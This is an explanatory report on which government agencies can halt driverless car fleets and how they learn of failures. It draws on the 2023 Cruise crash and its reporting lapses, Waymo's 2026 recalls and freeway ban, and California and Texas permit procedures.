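# Who can halt a deployed AI system when jurisdictions disagree: lessons from driverless car permits

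## What halting a deployed system means, and which governments can order it

A deployed AI system is one that the public already uses or encounters in daily life. A halt is any official act that stops all or part of such a system from operating, whatever its legal form. In the United States, much of the experience with halts comes from driverless taxis, because regulators have repeatedly suspended or restricted them and because city, state and federal governments all claim some authority over cars on public roads. When those governments disagree about whether a fleet should stop, the outcome depends on which one has the legal power to stop it and how much of the fleet's operation that power covers.

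### How a driverless taxi service works

Driverless taxi services let passengers book a ride by phone in a car with nobody in the driver's seat. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest such service in the US. It had roughly 4,000 cars in October 2026, according to Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (2026). It completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone in September 2026, about 51,000 a day, according to state data in Hubbard's *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026).

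The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues the state's permits to test and deploy driverless cars. Its *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* rules define an automated driving system as hardware and software that together can perform the entire driving task on a sustained basis. Each system has an operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and times in which its maker designed it to work. The DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* rules require a company applying for a permit to name this domain and certify that its cars cannot drive themselves outside it. A regulator can therefore stop part of a service by shrinking the domain, and the company carries out the order in software.

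When a car cannot continue a trip, it should bring itself to a stable stop, but a stopped car can block traffic. The California Senate Transportation Committee's *Autonomous Vehicles in California* (2026) recounts that a power outage in San Francisco in December 2025 left many Waymo cars stuck, mostly because they had difficulty at intersections where the traffic signals were out. A fleet that stopped in place on a regulator's order would block streets in the same way, so an orderly halt also has to clear the cars off the road.

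Remote staff help the cars but do not drive them. When a car is unsure, it sends a question to a remote assistant, and the system can use or reject the answer, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). In February 2026, about 70 assistants were on duty at a time for 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes the job similarly and points to its limits when a car or the people around it need urgent help.

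A driverless car company grounds cars in bulk by changing where and when its software will drive. On 18 May 2026 seven Waymo cars drove into freeway lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area, and Waymo stopped all freeway driving the next day, according to The American Bazaar's *Waymo recalls nearly 4000 robotaxis over risk of entering highway construction zones* (2026). Waymo began installing corrected software on 16 June and finished on 29 June, six weeks after the incident, according to its filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026).

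### The kinds of halt

The orders have similar names, and journalists tend to call them all bans, but they differ in who issues them and how much of the service can continue.

| Kind | Who orders it | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction | State permit agency | Everything outside the forbidden roads, areas, hours or conditions |
| Suspension | State permit agency | Cars with a human driver, and activity under any other permit still in force |
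| Revocation | State permit agency | As for a suspension, but the permission is gone and not merely on hold |
| Recall | The manufacturer, by choice or because NHTSA requires it | Often the whole fleet, while the company updates the software |
| Court injunction | A judge, at the request of a government or a private party | Whatever the order does not cover |
| Voluntary pause | The company | Whatever the company chooses |

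California has the most detailed permit orders on this list. A restriction there can reduce the number of cars, exclude a type of road or an area, shorten the hours of operation, or require a test driver in the car. In November 2026, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways but still allowed them on surface streets.

A suspension takes away a company's permission to operate until it meets stated conditions. California's DMV can suspend a permit with 30 days' written notice, and a company that requests a hearing within ten days gets one before the order takes effect. The DMV can also issue a summary suspension, which takes effect at once, on grounds that include misrepresentation of safety information and an "imminent hazard". The company then has five days to request a hearing, which the DMV must hold within 21 days of the request, and the suspension stays in effect in the meantime.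 A company can keep its other permits during a suspension. Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, could still test with human drivers after the DMV suspended its driverless permits in October 2023.

The California DMV lifts a revocation, like a suspension, once it is satisfied that the company has dealt with the problem. The threat of losing a licence can also be enough to make a company change its product. After a judge found in late 2025 that Tesla had misled buyers about its driver-assistance software, the DMV gave the company 60 days to correct the problem or lose its state licences to make and sell cars. According to the California Senate Transportation Committee, Tesla changed the product's name and kept the licences while it sued to overturn the ruling.

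A recall is the federal process by which a manufacturer must remedy a safety defect. Manufacturers start recalls, either unprompted or after an NHTSA investigation, which generally lasts 4 to 18 months, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2025). For driverless cars, the remedy is usually a software update. A recall does not by itself require cars to come off the road. When Waymo recalled its software over flooded roads in spring 2026, it tightened the weather limits on every affected car by 20 April while it continued to develop a permanent remedy, according to a letter from NHTSA (2026). A state can go further than the federal agency. California can immediately suspend the affected cars on grounds that include an open recall of the driving system.

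An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. A judge can use one to halt a deployed system, and a company can also ask for one to block a regulator's halt.

A company's voluntary pause is not strictly a halt, because it is not an official act, but it can cover more places than an official order. California's freeway restriction applied only in California. Waymo responded by stopping driverless freeway rides in all five of its freeway markets, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, as Potter reported in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The weakness of a pause is that the company also decides when it ends. If there is no official order, no regulator has to agree to the restart.

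### Who regulates the car, the driver and the street

The United States generally divides responsibility for cars and roads among federal, state and city governments, an arrangement that predates driverless cars. The federal government regulates the vehicle through NHTSA, which sets safety standards for design and performance, investigates defects and enforces recalls. States license drivers, write and enforce traffic law, inspect vehicles and set insurance rules. According to the Congressional Research Service, federal law expressly limits states' ability to set their own vehicle safety standards. Cities manage street closures, parking, local traffic ordinances, and police and fire crews.

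States handle permits for driverless cars, and California divides the work between two agencies. The DMV decides whether the cars may drive, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether a company may carry passengers in them.

California's cities have much less power to halt driverless cars. Emergency officials can order the cars out of an area for the length of an incident, and a company whose cars don't comply risks its permit, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Since July 2026, police officers have also been able to write a notice when a driverless car appears to break a state or local traffic law. The notice goes to the manufacturer and the DMV, which decides whether to take action against the permit.

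Self-driving software blurs the line between vehicle and driver because it is part of the car and does the driver's job. A person who drives into closed freeway lanes has broken a traffic law, which is a matter for the police. When Waymo's cars did this, their bad driving was also a defect in a part of the car, and it led to a federal recall. The acknowledgement letter from NHTSA (2026) lists the component as self-driving software and the number of units as 3,871.

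The states, for their part, have moved towards regulating the vehicle. California's rules define a "driver" as a natural person who controls the car when it is not driving itself, so a car in autonomous mode has no driver whose licence the state could take. The DMV holds the company to account instead. Before granting a deployment permit, it reviews a safety case, the company's structured argument, with evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The safety case has to cover cybersecurity and the safety of the AI itself. Reviewing it requires the DMV to judge engineering, which looks much like NHTSA's work.

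NHTSA has left states room to regulate automated vehicles. Most of its standards are written for vehicles with a human driver, and by July 2025 it had finished only one rule on automated driving, about protecting occupants in a crash. By then 34 states had passed laws on automated vehicles. The federal government and a state can therefore both plausibly claim the power to halt the same fleet for the same fault, but each can also treat the fault as the other's responsibility.

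### Preemption

Under preemption, a higher government's law displaces a lower government's law on the same matter. Federal preemption rests on the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution. *Federal Preemption* (Congressional Research Service, 2019) explains that Congress can preempt state law expressly, in the text of a statute, or by implication, where a court infers the intent from the statute's structure and purpose. States can displace their cities' rules in a similar way.

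A preempting law can set a minimum standard, which lawyers call a floor, or a maximum, which they call a ceiling. ChangeLab Solutions, a nonprofit that works on public health law, gives the Clean Water Act as an example of a floor, because states may adopt stricter pollution standards than the federal ones but not weaker ones. A ceiling would prohibit states from adopting stricter standards.

Whether a federal standard is a floor or a ceiling can determine whether a state may halt a system. Suppose federal law required driverless cars to stop correctly for 99 of every 100 school buses. If that figure is a floor, a state may require 999 in 1,000 and suspend a company that falls short. If it is a ceiling, a company that meets the federal figure can keep operating even if the state wants a stricter standard.

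Preempting laws often contain a savings clause, a provision that lists the powers they leave to lower governments. Under one common type, described in a guide from Duke University (2022), a company that complies with the federal statute can still be liable under state law. This lets an injured person sue for damages after a crash, but it does not give a state agency the power to take the cars off the road before another crash.

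The states' power to halt driverless cars currently depends partly on the lack of federal standards for automated driving. If NHTSA issued such standards, they could displace some state rules under existing law. The SELF DRIVE Act, which a House committee advanced by 12 votes to 11 in February 2026 (Smart Cities Dive, 2026), would also limit what states and cities may regulate if Congress passed it.

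### Two errors, and two ways to institutionalise them

A government that can halt a system can do so too late, after a crash that an earlier order would have prevented, or needlessly, when the danger was small or whatever replaces the system is worse. No arrangement removes both errors. If an agency acts on weaker evidence, it will halt systems too late less often but needlessly more often, and requiring stronger evidence has the opposite effect.

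Delaying a halt is risky with driverless fleets because the cars share software, so a flaw in one is probably a flaw in many. On one day in May 2026, for example, seven cars entered the same kind of closed lanes. A needless halt deprives people of rides and may also make travel less safe, since human drivers will take over some of those trips. Waymo says its cars have 80% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers. Critics answer that two deaths in 127 million miles is nearly double the human rate. The California Senate Transportation Committee repeats that figure but warns that the numbers are too small to settle the matter.

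The warning deserves more weight than the figure. At the 2024 national rate of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had about 1.5 deaths over 127 million miles, so "nearly double" is too strong. A fleet exactly as safe as the average human driver would also have two or more deaths over that distance more than 40% of the time. A regulator deciding this week whether to order a halt therefore cannot base the decision on the death count.

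California's DMV can halt driverless cars sooner when the danger is greater. If it finds an "imminent hazard", meaning a condition likely enough to cause severe injury that operations can't safely continue until an investigation is complete, it may stop the cars first and investigate afterwards, even though some of these halts will prove needless. Ordinary violations carry a 30-day notice, so some halts will come late.

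Even an honest and competent agency will make those errors, whereas capture and paralysis are faults in the arrangement itself. A regulator is captured when it consistently serves an interest it regulates, or that interest's rivals, instead of the public. For example, the inspectors in a permit office might all hope to work for the robotaxi company they inspect, and so, when they receive forty reports of its cars running red lights over two years, they close each one as an isolated event. Capture can produce either error, because an office that suspended the fleet over every stalled car to please taxi owners would be just as captured.

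Paralysis is failure to act on a known danger because no authority has the power to act, several must agree, or each is waiting for another. Suppose driverless cars keep stopping across the exit of a fire station, and the city, the state agency and the federal agency have all seen video of it. The city issued no permit that it could suspend. The state agency is waiting for the result of a federal investigation. The federal agency has not opened one because it regards blocked driveways as a traffic matter for the state, so the cars are back the next morning.

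## Learning that something went wrong

A regulator can only use its power to halt a fleet if it knows what the cars did, and most of the evidence belongs to the company, which owns the cameras and driving logs and employs the remote staff. After a crash in San Francisco in October 2023, California's DMV took 22 days to suspend Cruise's driverless permits. For about half of that time, it did not have the video that showed the worst part of the crash.

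### The crash of 2 October 2023

At about 9:30 pm, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in a crosswalk and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her still underneath, and travelled about 20 feet at up to 7 mph before stopping again, according to the California DMV's suspension order (2023). The car moved because its detection system had not registered a person beneath it, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

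A regulator most needed to know about the pullover. The Nissan's driver, who fled, had caused the first impact, and Cruise argued that its car had reacted faster than most people would have. But Cruise had designed its cars to pull over after a collision, so any other car in the fleet might have done the same.

Cruise's staff learned of the dragging within hours. Cruise and General Motors later hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with the CPUC. At 3:45 am on 3 October, a Cruise director who had looked at data from the remote assistance centre posted in a company chat channel that the car had moved after the impact, apparently with the pedestrian under it. More than 100 employees had heard about the dragging before Cruise briefed government officials that day. Early that afternoon, engineers and safety staff asked whether to ground the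 fleet until they had a fix. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer decided that the data did not justify grounding the fleet.

### What each government heard

Cruise briefed several governments on 3 October, and they came away with different accounts.

| Government body | Power over the fleet | What Cruise told it on 3 October | When it saw or received the full video |
|---|---|---|---|
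| San Francisco police, fire and transport agencies | None over permits | The whole crash, including the dragging, by Cruise's account | 3 October |
| NHTSA | Could investigate and require a recall | A summary without the dragging, with a video that cut out | 3 October, after the meeting |
| DMV | Permit to drive | A summary without the dragging; the two sides dispute which video it saw | 13 October |
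| CPUC | Permit to carry passengers | By phone, that the car stopped immediately | 19 October |

The two agencies that could suspend Cruise's permits were the last to get the full video. The DMV stated in its order that the footage it saw on 3 October ended at the car's first stop, that Cruise did not mention any further movement, and that the DMV learned of the pullover from another government agency. *What to Know*, a law firm's web page, identifies that agency as NHTSA. The source is weak, but the dates fit, since NHTSA had held the full video for days by then.

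Cruise replied in a blog post on the day of the suspension that it had "proactively shared information" with all three regulators shortly after the crash, including the full video. This was wrong about the CPUC, at least. Ashlyn Kong, the CPUC's lead analyst on driverless cars, swore in *Declaration of Ashlyn Kong in Support of Order to Show Cause* (2023) that Cruise had not shown or offered her any video when it phoned on 3 October. But Cruise employees told Quinn Emanuel that the CPUC had declined an offer to see it. The CPUC asked for video in writing on 5 October, according to *Declaration of Bezawit Dilgassa*, and Cruise supplied it two weeks later.

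The dispute with the DMV is harder to settle. Most of the Cruise employees at the meeting who spoke to Quinn Emanuel recalled that their colleague played the full 45-second video, with interruptions from a bad internet connection. One employee shared the DMV's recollection that he did not. A forensic examination of the colleague's computer was inconclusive. Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had probably played the full video, or tried to, and that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead. It also considered the question "really beside the point", because nobody from Cruise told the DMV about the dragging. Cruise had planned to play the video without explaining it and wait for questions. One interviewee said that a colleague remarked after the meeting that they were "kind of lucky they didn't ask".

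Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 current and former Cruise employees and contractors but no regulators. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) pointed out that the firm's clients included General Motors as well as Cruise, and that its report left out General Motors' internal discussions. The report's criticisms of Cruise are therefore easier to trust than its conclusion about Cruise's intentions.

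By then, people outside Cruise knew about the dragging. Aaron Peskin, the president of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, told a Forbes reporter about it, and Forbes published the claim on 6 October. Cruise chose not to respond. On 10 October, the DMV wrote to Cruise asking for a longer video.

### The suspension and the penalties

On 24 October, the California DMV suspended both of Cruise's driverless permits with immediate effect. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists two grounds for each permit. For the deployment permit, which covered the car in the crash, the DMV found that the vehicles were not safe for the public's operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. For the driverless testing permit, it found that Cruise's acts or omissions made testing an unreasonable risk, and that public safety required an immediate suspension. In the order on the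 testing permit, the DMV explained that the pullover suggested Cruise's cars might not respond safely when a pedestrian was involved, and that Cruise's silence had hindered its evaluation of them.

Cruise's silence explains at most half of the delay. The DMV received the full video eleven days after the crash and took another eleven days to act. Cruise's driverless fleet, which the company had halved in August at the DMV's request, stayed in service throughout.

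The fines came much later and punished the reporting failures, not the crash:

- In June 2024, Cruise settled with the CPUC for $112,500, the maximum available, according to Claims Journal (2024). This was $7,500 for each of the 15 days on which Cruise withheld information.
- In September 2024, it agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million because its first two written reports left out the dragging. NHTSA's *Consent Order* also required two years of regular reports on the company's operations, software changes and traffic violations.
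- In November 2024, it admitted to providing a false record to influence a federal investigation and accepted a $500,000 criminal fine. Prosecutors agreed to defer the case for three years on condition that Cruise complied with the agreement.

The penalties totaled about $2.1 million. The two federal penalties were based on Cruise's written statements. NHTSA's form asked for a description of events before, during and after the crash. A paralegal who did not know about the dragging drafted the first report, and Cruise's lawyers did not add the dragging to it. The second report, which he filed a week later without a lawyer's review, stated that there was nothing new. Cruise first described the dragging in a report to NHTSA on 3 November, after General Motors pressed it to do so.

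### Federal crash reports

NHTSA collects crash reports under an order it first issued in 2021. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect in June 2025 and lasts until April 2028. It applies only to the manufacturers and operators that NHTSA names, 106 as of May 2026. A driverless car crash is reportable if the driving system was on at any point between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of the crash.

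The deadline depends on how serious the crash is. A company has five calendar days to report a crash in which somebody dies or goes to hospital, a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, an air bag deploys, or a vehicle needs towing. Reports of less serious crashes are due on the 15th of the following month. These include crashes with more than $1,000 of expected property damage, and crashes with less damage in which the driverless car hit something or was the only vehicle involved. The time limit runs from when the company receives any information about a crash, including a news report, even if it has not verified it. A late, incomplete or untruthful report can cost the company up to $27,874 per violation per day.

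These deadlines are looser than the ones Cruise faced. In 2023, a serious crash required a report within one day and an update on the tenth day. Under the current rules, a company in Cruise's position would have until 7 October to file its first report. It would have to include everything it knew by then, but could wait until 15 November to report any material fact it learned later in October. In 2023, the DMV suspended Cruise three weeks before that date.

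The order also excludes incidents without a physical impact. A company doesn't have to report that its driverless car drove into closed freeway lanes or blocked a fire engine if nothing got hit. Some commenters on the order in 2026 wanted NHTSA to add near misses, but the agency refused in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) because of the extra work for companies. It already expects about 9,600 reports a year, including those on driver-assistance systems, so adding more would be a real burden. However, NHTSA regards the reports as an early warning of where to investigate, and near misses could reveal a dangerous flaw before anyone gets hurt.

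State regulators do not receive these reports directly. NHTSA publishes the data every month, but a company can ask it to keep three fields confidential: the software version, whether the car was inside its operational design domain, and the narrative. NHTSA says federal law forbids it to release the confidential parts to anyone else, including state governments. The narrative is where Cruise should have described the dragging. A state that relied on the federal reports might know that a car had hit a pedestrian without learning what the car did next.

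### State reports

In 2023, California required less reporting from cars that carried the public than from test cars. A company with a testing permit had to send the DMV a written description of a collision within ten days. According to Quinn Emanuel's report for Cruise, the company decided that this requirement did not cover cars under a deployment permit. It therefore sent the DMV only an insurance form, which has no space to describe the crash.

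This gap could also affect the CPUC, which relies partly on the DMV's rules. Companies that carry passengers must send the CPUC every report that the DMV requires, at the same time as they send it to the DMV. When the DMV requires no report, the CPUC gets none under this rule. The CPUC tried to address this gap in its *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023), where it argued that Cruise had also broken the CPUC's own reporting rule by failing to disclose the dragging to the DMV. In a later settlement, Cruise agreed to send the CPUC reports of its collisions in California.

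Since 2026, California's reports have also covered system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking. The DMV can therefore learn about events that companies do not have to report to NHTSA, such as a car that stalls in an intersection without hitting anything. The reports go to the state, not to the city where the car stalled.

NHTSA wants federal requirements to replace what it calls an "onerous patchwork" of state rules, and a bill in Congress would bar states from requiring their own crash reports. A single federal report would be simpler for companies, but the agencies that issue permits would know less than they do now unless NHTSA could share the confidential parts.

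### Police, fire crews and public video

Police and fire crews are often at the scene of a crash within minutes, so they do not need a company to tell them about it, but their early accounts can be badly incomplete. After the Cruise crash, the fire department's news release mentioned the driverless car but not the Nissan, and the first news articles blamed Cruise for the whole accident. The police could have impounded the car, but they let Cruise take it back to its own facility in exchange for a 14-second video, which ended before the pullover.

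Fire crews also record problems that never appear in crash reports. By 7 August 2023, driverless cars had got in the way of San Francisco's first responders more than 50 times, sometimes by driving over fire hoses. The CPUC had this evidence when it let Cruise expand its service that month, but did not require the company to track or report such incidents. The new police notices to the DMV partly fill the gap, but they cover only apparent traffic violations and do not go directly to NHTSA.

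Videos that bystanders post online can matter a great deal to a regulator, although nobody has to send them in and nobody checks that they are complete. On 16 October 2023, NHTSA opened an investigation into how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians, citing four incidents. Cruise had reported two, and NHTSA knew of the other two only from social media. Public videos are most useful for showing that something happened, but they rarely show what the software detected or why the car moved. A regulator needs to know both to judge whether the rest of the fleet is dangerous.

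### What to secure in the first days

A regulator should ask for the raw video as a file on the first day. It should specify the cameras and the start and end times, because a company may have several versions. Cruise's staff made or discussed clips of 4, 12, 14 and 21 seconds, and what they called the full video lasted 45 seconds. The DMV made a good request, but a week late. On 10 October, it asked for all nine camera views, from 60 seconds before the impact until police told the remote staff to disable the car. NHTSA sent Cruise an upload link on the morning of 3 October and had the 45-second video less than three hours later.

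Impounding the car would protect the evidence but could delay access to it, since Cruise had to return its car to base before it could extract the data. As a compromise, an official could go with the car and copy the data as soon as the company extracts it.

Regulators also need the driving logs, because people can miss things in a video. The dragging was visible in only one of the nine camera views, and a Cruise vice-president who watched the full video with the mayor's transport adviser said she did not notice it. The logs record the car's position and speed, so they would show that it moved again after the first stop. They can also help regulators work out why. Before the meeting with NHTSA, a Cruise director prepared an explanation that remote assistance had classed the crash as a minor collision and the car's design then allowed it to pull over. A regulator could not check that from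 video alone.

Remote staff's accounts may be lost sooner, because memories fade and people leave. According to notes that a Cruise employee took about a week after the crash, one remote operator had seen and heard "the bumps", and another had seen the car already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel learned about these two operators only after Cruise laid off much of its staff in December. One declined an interview and the other did not reply. A regulator should ask at once for the operators' names, messages and audio recordings, along with any photographs from company staff at the scene. A contractor took more than 100 photographs and videos of the Cruise crash, some showing a trail of blood along the car's path.

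Finally, the company should give a written account of everything the car did before, during and after the crash, and name the person responsible for the account. After months of work, investigators could not establish what Cruise had shown the DMV on a video call, but there was no doubt about what it had left out of its written reports to NHTSA. The company should send the account with the video and logs so that the regulator's staff can compare them immediately. On 3 October 2023, NHTSA received the full video at 1:40 pm and Cruise's incomplete report at 2:37 pm, but according to Cruise employees, it first raised the dragging with the company ten days later.

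## Finding the state agency that can order a stop

A regulator that knows a fleet is dangerous still needs legal authority to stop it. Most driverless cars in the United States operate in California, Arizona and Texas, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The three states have assigned the authority to stop them differently. In California, two agencies each control part of a robotaxi service. Until 2026, no Texas agency had a permit it could suspend. In Arizona, the governor himself ordered the best-known halt.

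### California: one permit for the car, another for the ride

A company that wants to sell driverless rides in California needs a deployment permit from the DMV before it can apply to the CPUC. The CPUC then licenses it as a charter-party carrier, the same legal category as limousine firms, and adds conditions for driverless service.

The California DMV's *Order to Adopt Title 13, Division 1, Chapter 1, Article 3.8* allows the department to suspend, revoke or restrict a deployment permit, with 30 days' notice, on any of ten grounds. Most concern compliance, such as lapsed insurance, misleading reports or an unanswered request for information. The main safety ground is that the DMV has good cause to find "an unreasonable risk of accident, death, injury, or exacerbating injury". "Exacerbating injury" would cover a crash like Cruise's, where the car worsened injuries that another driver had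 caused.

The DMV applies almost the same test before it approves a permit, when it must be satisfied that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk. To suspend a permit on this ground, it has to reverse that earlier conclusion, and it will usually need new evidence. The suspension rule gives no crash rate at which a risk becomes unreasonable, which leaves the DMV a lot of discretion and gives a company plenty to argue about at a hearing.

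The DMV can act immediately on nine grounds, including an imminent hazard. If a fleet brakes too sharply and other drivers rear-end its cars slightly more often than they rear-end human-driven ones, the DMV might call that an unreasonable risk, but it could probably wait out the 30-day notice period. If the cars are driving towards road workers, somebody could die in that time.

Some of the immediate grounds require no finding of danger, such as misrepresenting safety information or deploying a self-driving function that the company left out of its application. These grounds can be easier to prove than a hazard because the DMV only has to compare what the company told it with the facts, not predict what the cars will do next.

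A drafting problem also weakens the general safety ground for a 30-day suspension. The ground appears in the rules on deployment but refers to "autonomous vehicle testing", so a company with a deployment permit could argue that it doesn't apply because carrying the public is not testing. The DMV's emergency power does not have this weakness, because the hazard ground for an immediate suspension refers to deployment.

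By June 2026, the DMV had taken permits away from only two companies, Pony.ai and Cruise, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee. Pony.ai lost its permit after one of its test cars hit a centre divider and a traffic sign in October 2021. The DMV let the company drive again by late 2022, but only with a safety driver. Until April 2026, the DMV could not order anything milder than a suspension, which may explain why it used that power so seldom.

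The CPUC regulates the business of carrying passengers. Under California's Public Utilities Code, it can suspend or cancel a charter carrier's permit if the company breaks the statute, the terms of the permit or a commission order. It therefore has to decide whether the company broke a rule, which is different from deciding whether the cars are too dangerous to drive. The DMV's new rules did not change the CPUC's requirements, according to the legal blog Inside Global Tech.

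A halt by the DMV effectively binds the CPUC. A company must hold a DMV deployment permit to sell driverless rides, so if it loses the permit, it has to stop the paid service. DMV restrictions have a similar effect, because the CPUC authorises rides within the operational design domain that the DMV has approved. When the DMV removes freeways from that domain, paid freeway rides also stop.

A halt by the CPUC does not bind the DMV. If the CPUC suspended a company's passenger service, the cars could keep driving empty or making deliveries, because a deployment permit stays valid until the DMV suspends or revokes it or the company gives it up. The DMV's rules list several decisions by other regulators that justify a suspension, including federal orders that take commercial vehicles out of service. A CPUC order is not on the list, so the DMV would need other grounds to suspend the permit.

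This makes sense if the company's failure affects only its passengers. If a company ignores harassment in shared rides, for example, running its cars empty prevents that harm. But if the CPUC's evidence showed that the cars were driving dangerously, pedestrians would remain at risk until the DMV reached the same conclusion.

### Waymo's expansion and its freeway ban

On 14 August 2026, the CPUC approved a large expansion of Waymo's service. Less than three months later, the DMV barred the company's driverless cars from California's freeways. The decisions look inconsistent because the agencies were answering different questions.

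According to the R Street Institute's opinion piece *Robotaxis Make Headway in California* (2026), the expansion added 12 counties, for a total of 18, and brought in Sacramento and San Diego. It covered freeways and city streets, day and night, including in rain and fog.

The DMV had already approved the new areas on 21 November 2025. When Waymo applied to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) in January 2026, the commission's staff only had to decide whether Waymo's updated passenger safety plan met the CPUC's requirements. Such a plan must explain how passengers find the right car, how they can contact the company during a ride, and what the company does about hostile people inside or outside the car. Staff asked for more detail on how Waymo keeps unaccompanied children out of its cars and how it protects riders during a major disruption. They then approved the plan in *Disposition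 of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026).

San Diego's transit agency had protested that stalled Waymo cars could block its buses and trolleys. The commission's staff answered that the safe operation of the cars on public roads was a matter for the DMV. Staff could not have refused the expansion on this ground even if they had agreed with the protest, because the commission had delegated only the review of the plan to them, and its procedure does not allow protests that reopen its earlier policy decisions.

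In November, the DMV found that Waymo's cars were an imminent hazard because they kept entering zones with workers and equipment in them. Dahlstrom-Eckman reported in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* that three cars had driven into a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, and another had appeared to try to get past a Highway Patrol traffic break. Similar incidents had happened in May, and the DMV had already required corrective action. The new order took effect on 11 November and covered both the deployment permit and the driverless testing permit, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo therefore could not return the same cars to the freeway for testing.

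The decisions do not contradict each other, because a company can have a good plan for its passengers while its cars endanger road workers. But their timing shows a weakness in the arrangement. The DMV approved the expansion about six months before the incidents in May 2026. About three months after the incidents, the CPUC gave the last approval Waymo needed before entering 12 new counties. It relied on the DMV's earlier judgement of road safety, and its letter does not mention the incidents.

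The DMV had the power to step in at any point. It may have had reason to think the problem was over, since Waymo had finished installing its software fix in June. But the procedure did not require either agency to ask again whether the cars were ready.

### Texas: an agency with a slow power

In 2017, Texas barred its cities and state agencies from regulating driverless cars. State law required the cars to be insured and registered, carry a data recorder and be able to obey traffic law. It treated the driving system as licensed to operate the vehicle but included no procedure for suspending that licence. A police officer could write a ticket for a driverless car, but the company operating it held no permit that a state agency could revoke.

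Texas gained a state agency that can order a stop in 2025, through the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807*. The law keeps the ban on city regulation but removes the general ban on regulation by state agencies, as the Legislature's *Bill Analysis* confirms. Companies that carry passengers or goods without a human driver now need an authorisation from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles (Texas DMV). Operating without one is a crime, and each day is a separate offence.

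The law took effect on 1 September 2025, but companies did not have to comply until 28 May 2026, 90 days after the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles' rules came into force. On 2 June, the department announced in *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026) that enforcement had begun and that the public could file complaints online.

An authorisation is easy to get in Texas. The company states in writing that its cars meet the legal requirements, and certifies that it has given the state's public safety department a plan for emergency crews. The Texas DMV must approve any complete application. The authorisation has no fee and no expiry date, according to the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles' *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*. California's DMV reviews a safety case before the cars start work, but the Texas DMV does not, so Texas depends more heavily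 on its power to stop them later.

To use this power over a safety problem, the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles must find that a car is not in safe operational condition and that its operation endangers the public. Endangering the public means the car has caused, or is likely to cause, serious bodily injury. Texas criminal law defines this as an injury that creates a substantial risk of death, or that causes death, permanent disfigurement or a lasting loss of bodily function. The department warns that it is unlikely to act on cases that fall short of this standard, which a fleet that often stalls in intersections might never meet.

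If the Texas DMV makes both findings, it still has to follow a sequence of steps before the cars stop:

1. It sends the company a notice of what it intends to do, with its evidence, and allows a reasonable time to correct the problem. It can extend this time if the company asks.
2. If the company corrects the problem, and certifies that it has done so with an explanation of how, the cars keep running.
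3. Otherwise the agency issues a decision to suspend, revoke, cancel or restrict the authorisation. The company has ten days to ask for a review, and the agency has ten days to complete it.
4. The halt takes effect when the agency upholds its decision, or on the 11th day if the company did not ask for a review.
5. The company then has ten days to request a hearing before a separate body, the State Office of Administrative Hearings. If this office does not hold the hearing within 60 days of the agency's final determination, the company automatically gets its authorisation back.

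A company that asks for a review on the last day can keep its cars on the road for up to 20 days after the decision, in addition to the time it had to make corrections. California's DMV could stop the same cars on the day it found an imminent hazard.

The Texas DMV can suspend a company's authorisation immediately only if the company fails to supply an updated document within five days of a request. A missing document could therefore stop a Texas fleet sooner than a series of serious crashes could. The agency must lift the suspension promptly once it receives the document.

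The law also makes it awkward to halt a whole fleet. In *Chapter 220. Automated Motor Vehicles* (2025), the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles interprets the law as giving it power over individual vehicles, because the text refers to restrictions on "the" vehicle, not a fleet. The agency could presumably name every car in one notice, but a company could argue that evidence about one car does not prove that another is unsafe, even when both run the same software.

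The Texas procedure protects companies and their passengers from needless halts. If a company can correct a fault with a software update in three days, the public may not need a suspension. A formal notice could also push a company to pause its own service. But if the company disputes the danger and keeps operating, the Texas DMV cannot issue an emergency order, because the law makes this procedure the only way it can suspend or restrict an authorisation.

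Texas cities have no formal part in the decision. When the Texas DMV wrote its rules, Austin asked whether cities could be parties when the agency decides on authorisations. Austin also asked for a 24-hour emergency contact at each company, to help the city keep the cars out of an area during an emergency. Dallas wanted companies to submit their crash history. The agency replied that it had no authority to grant any of these requests. Local police can still enforce traffic law, and the company that holds the authorisation receives the ticket.

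### Arizona: an order from the governor

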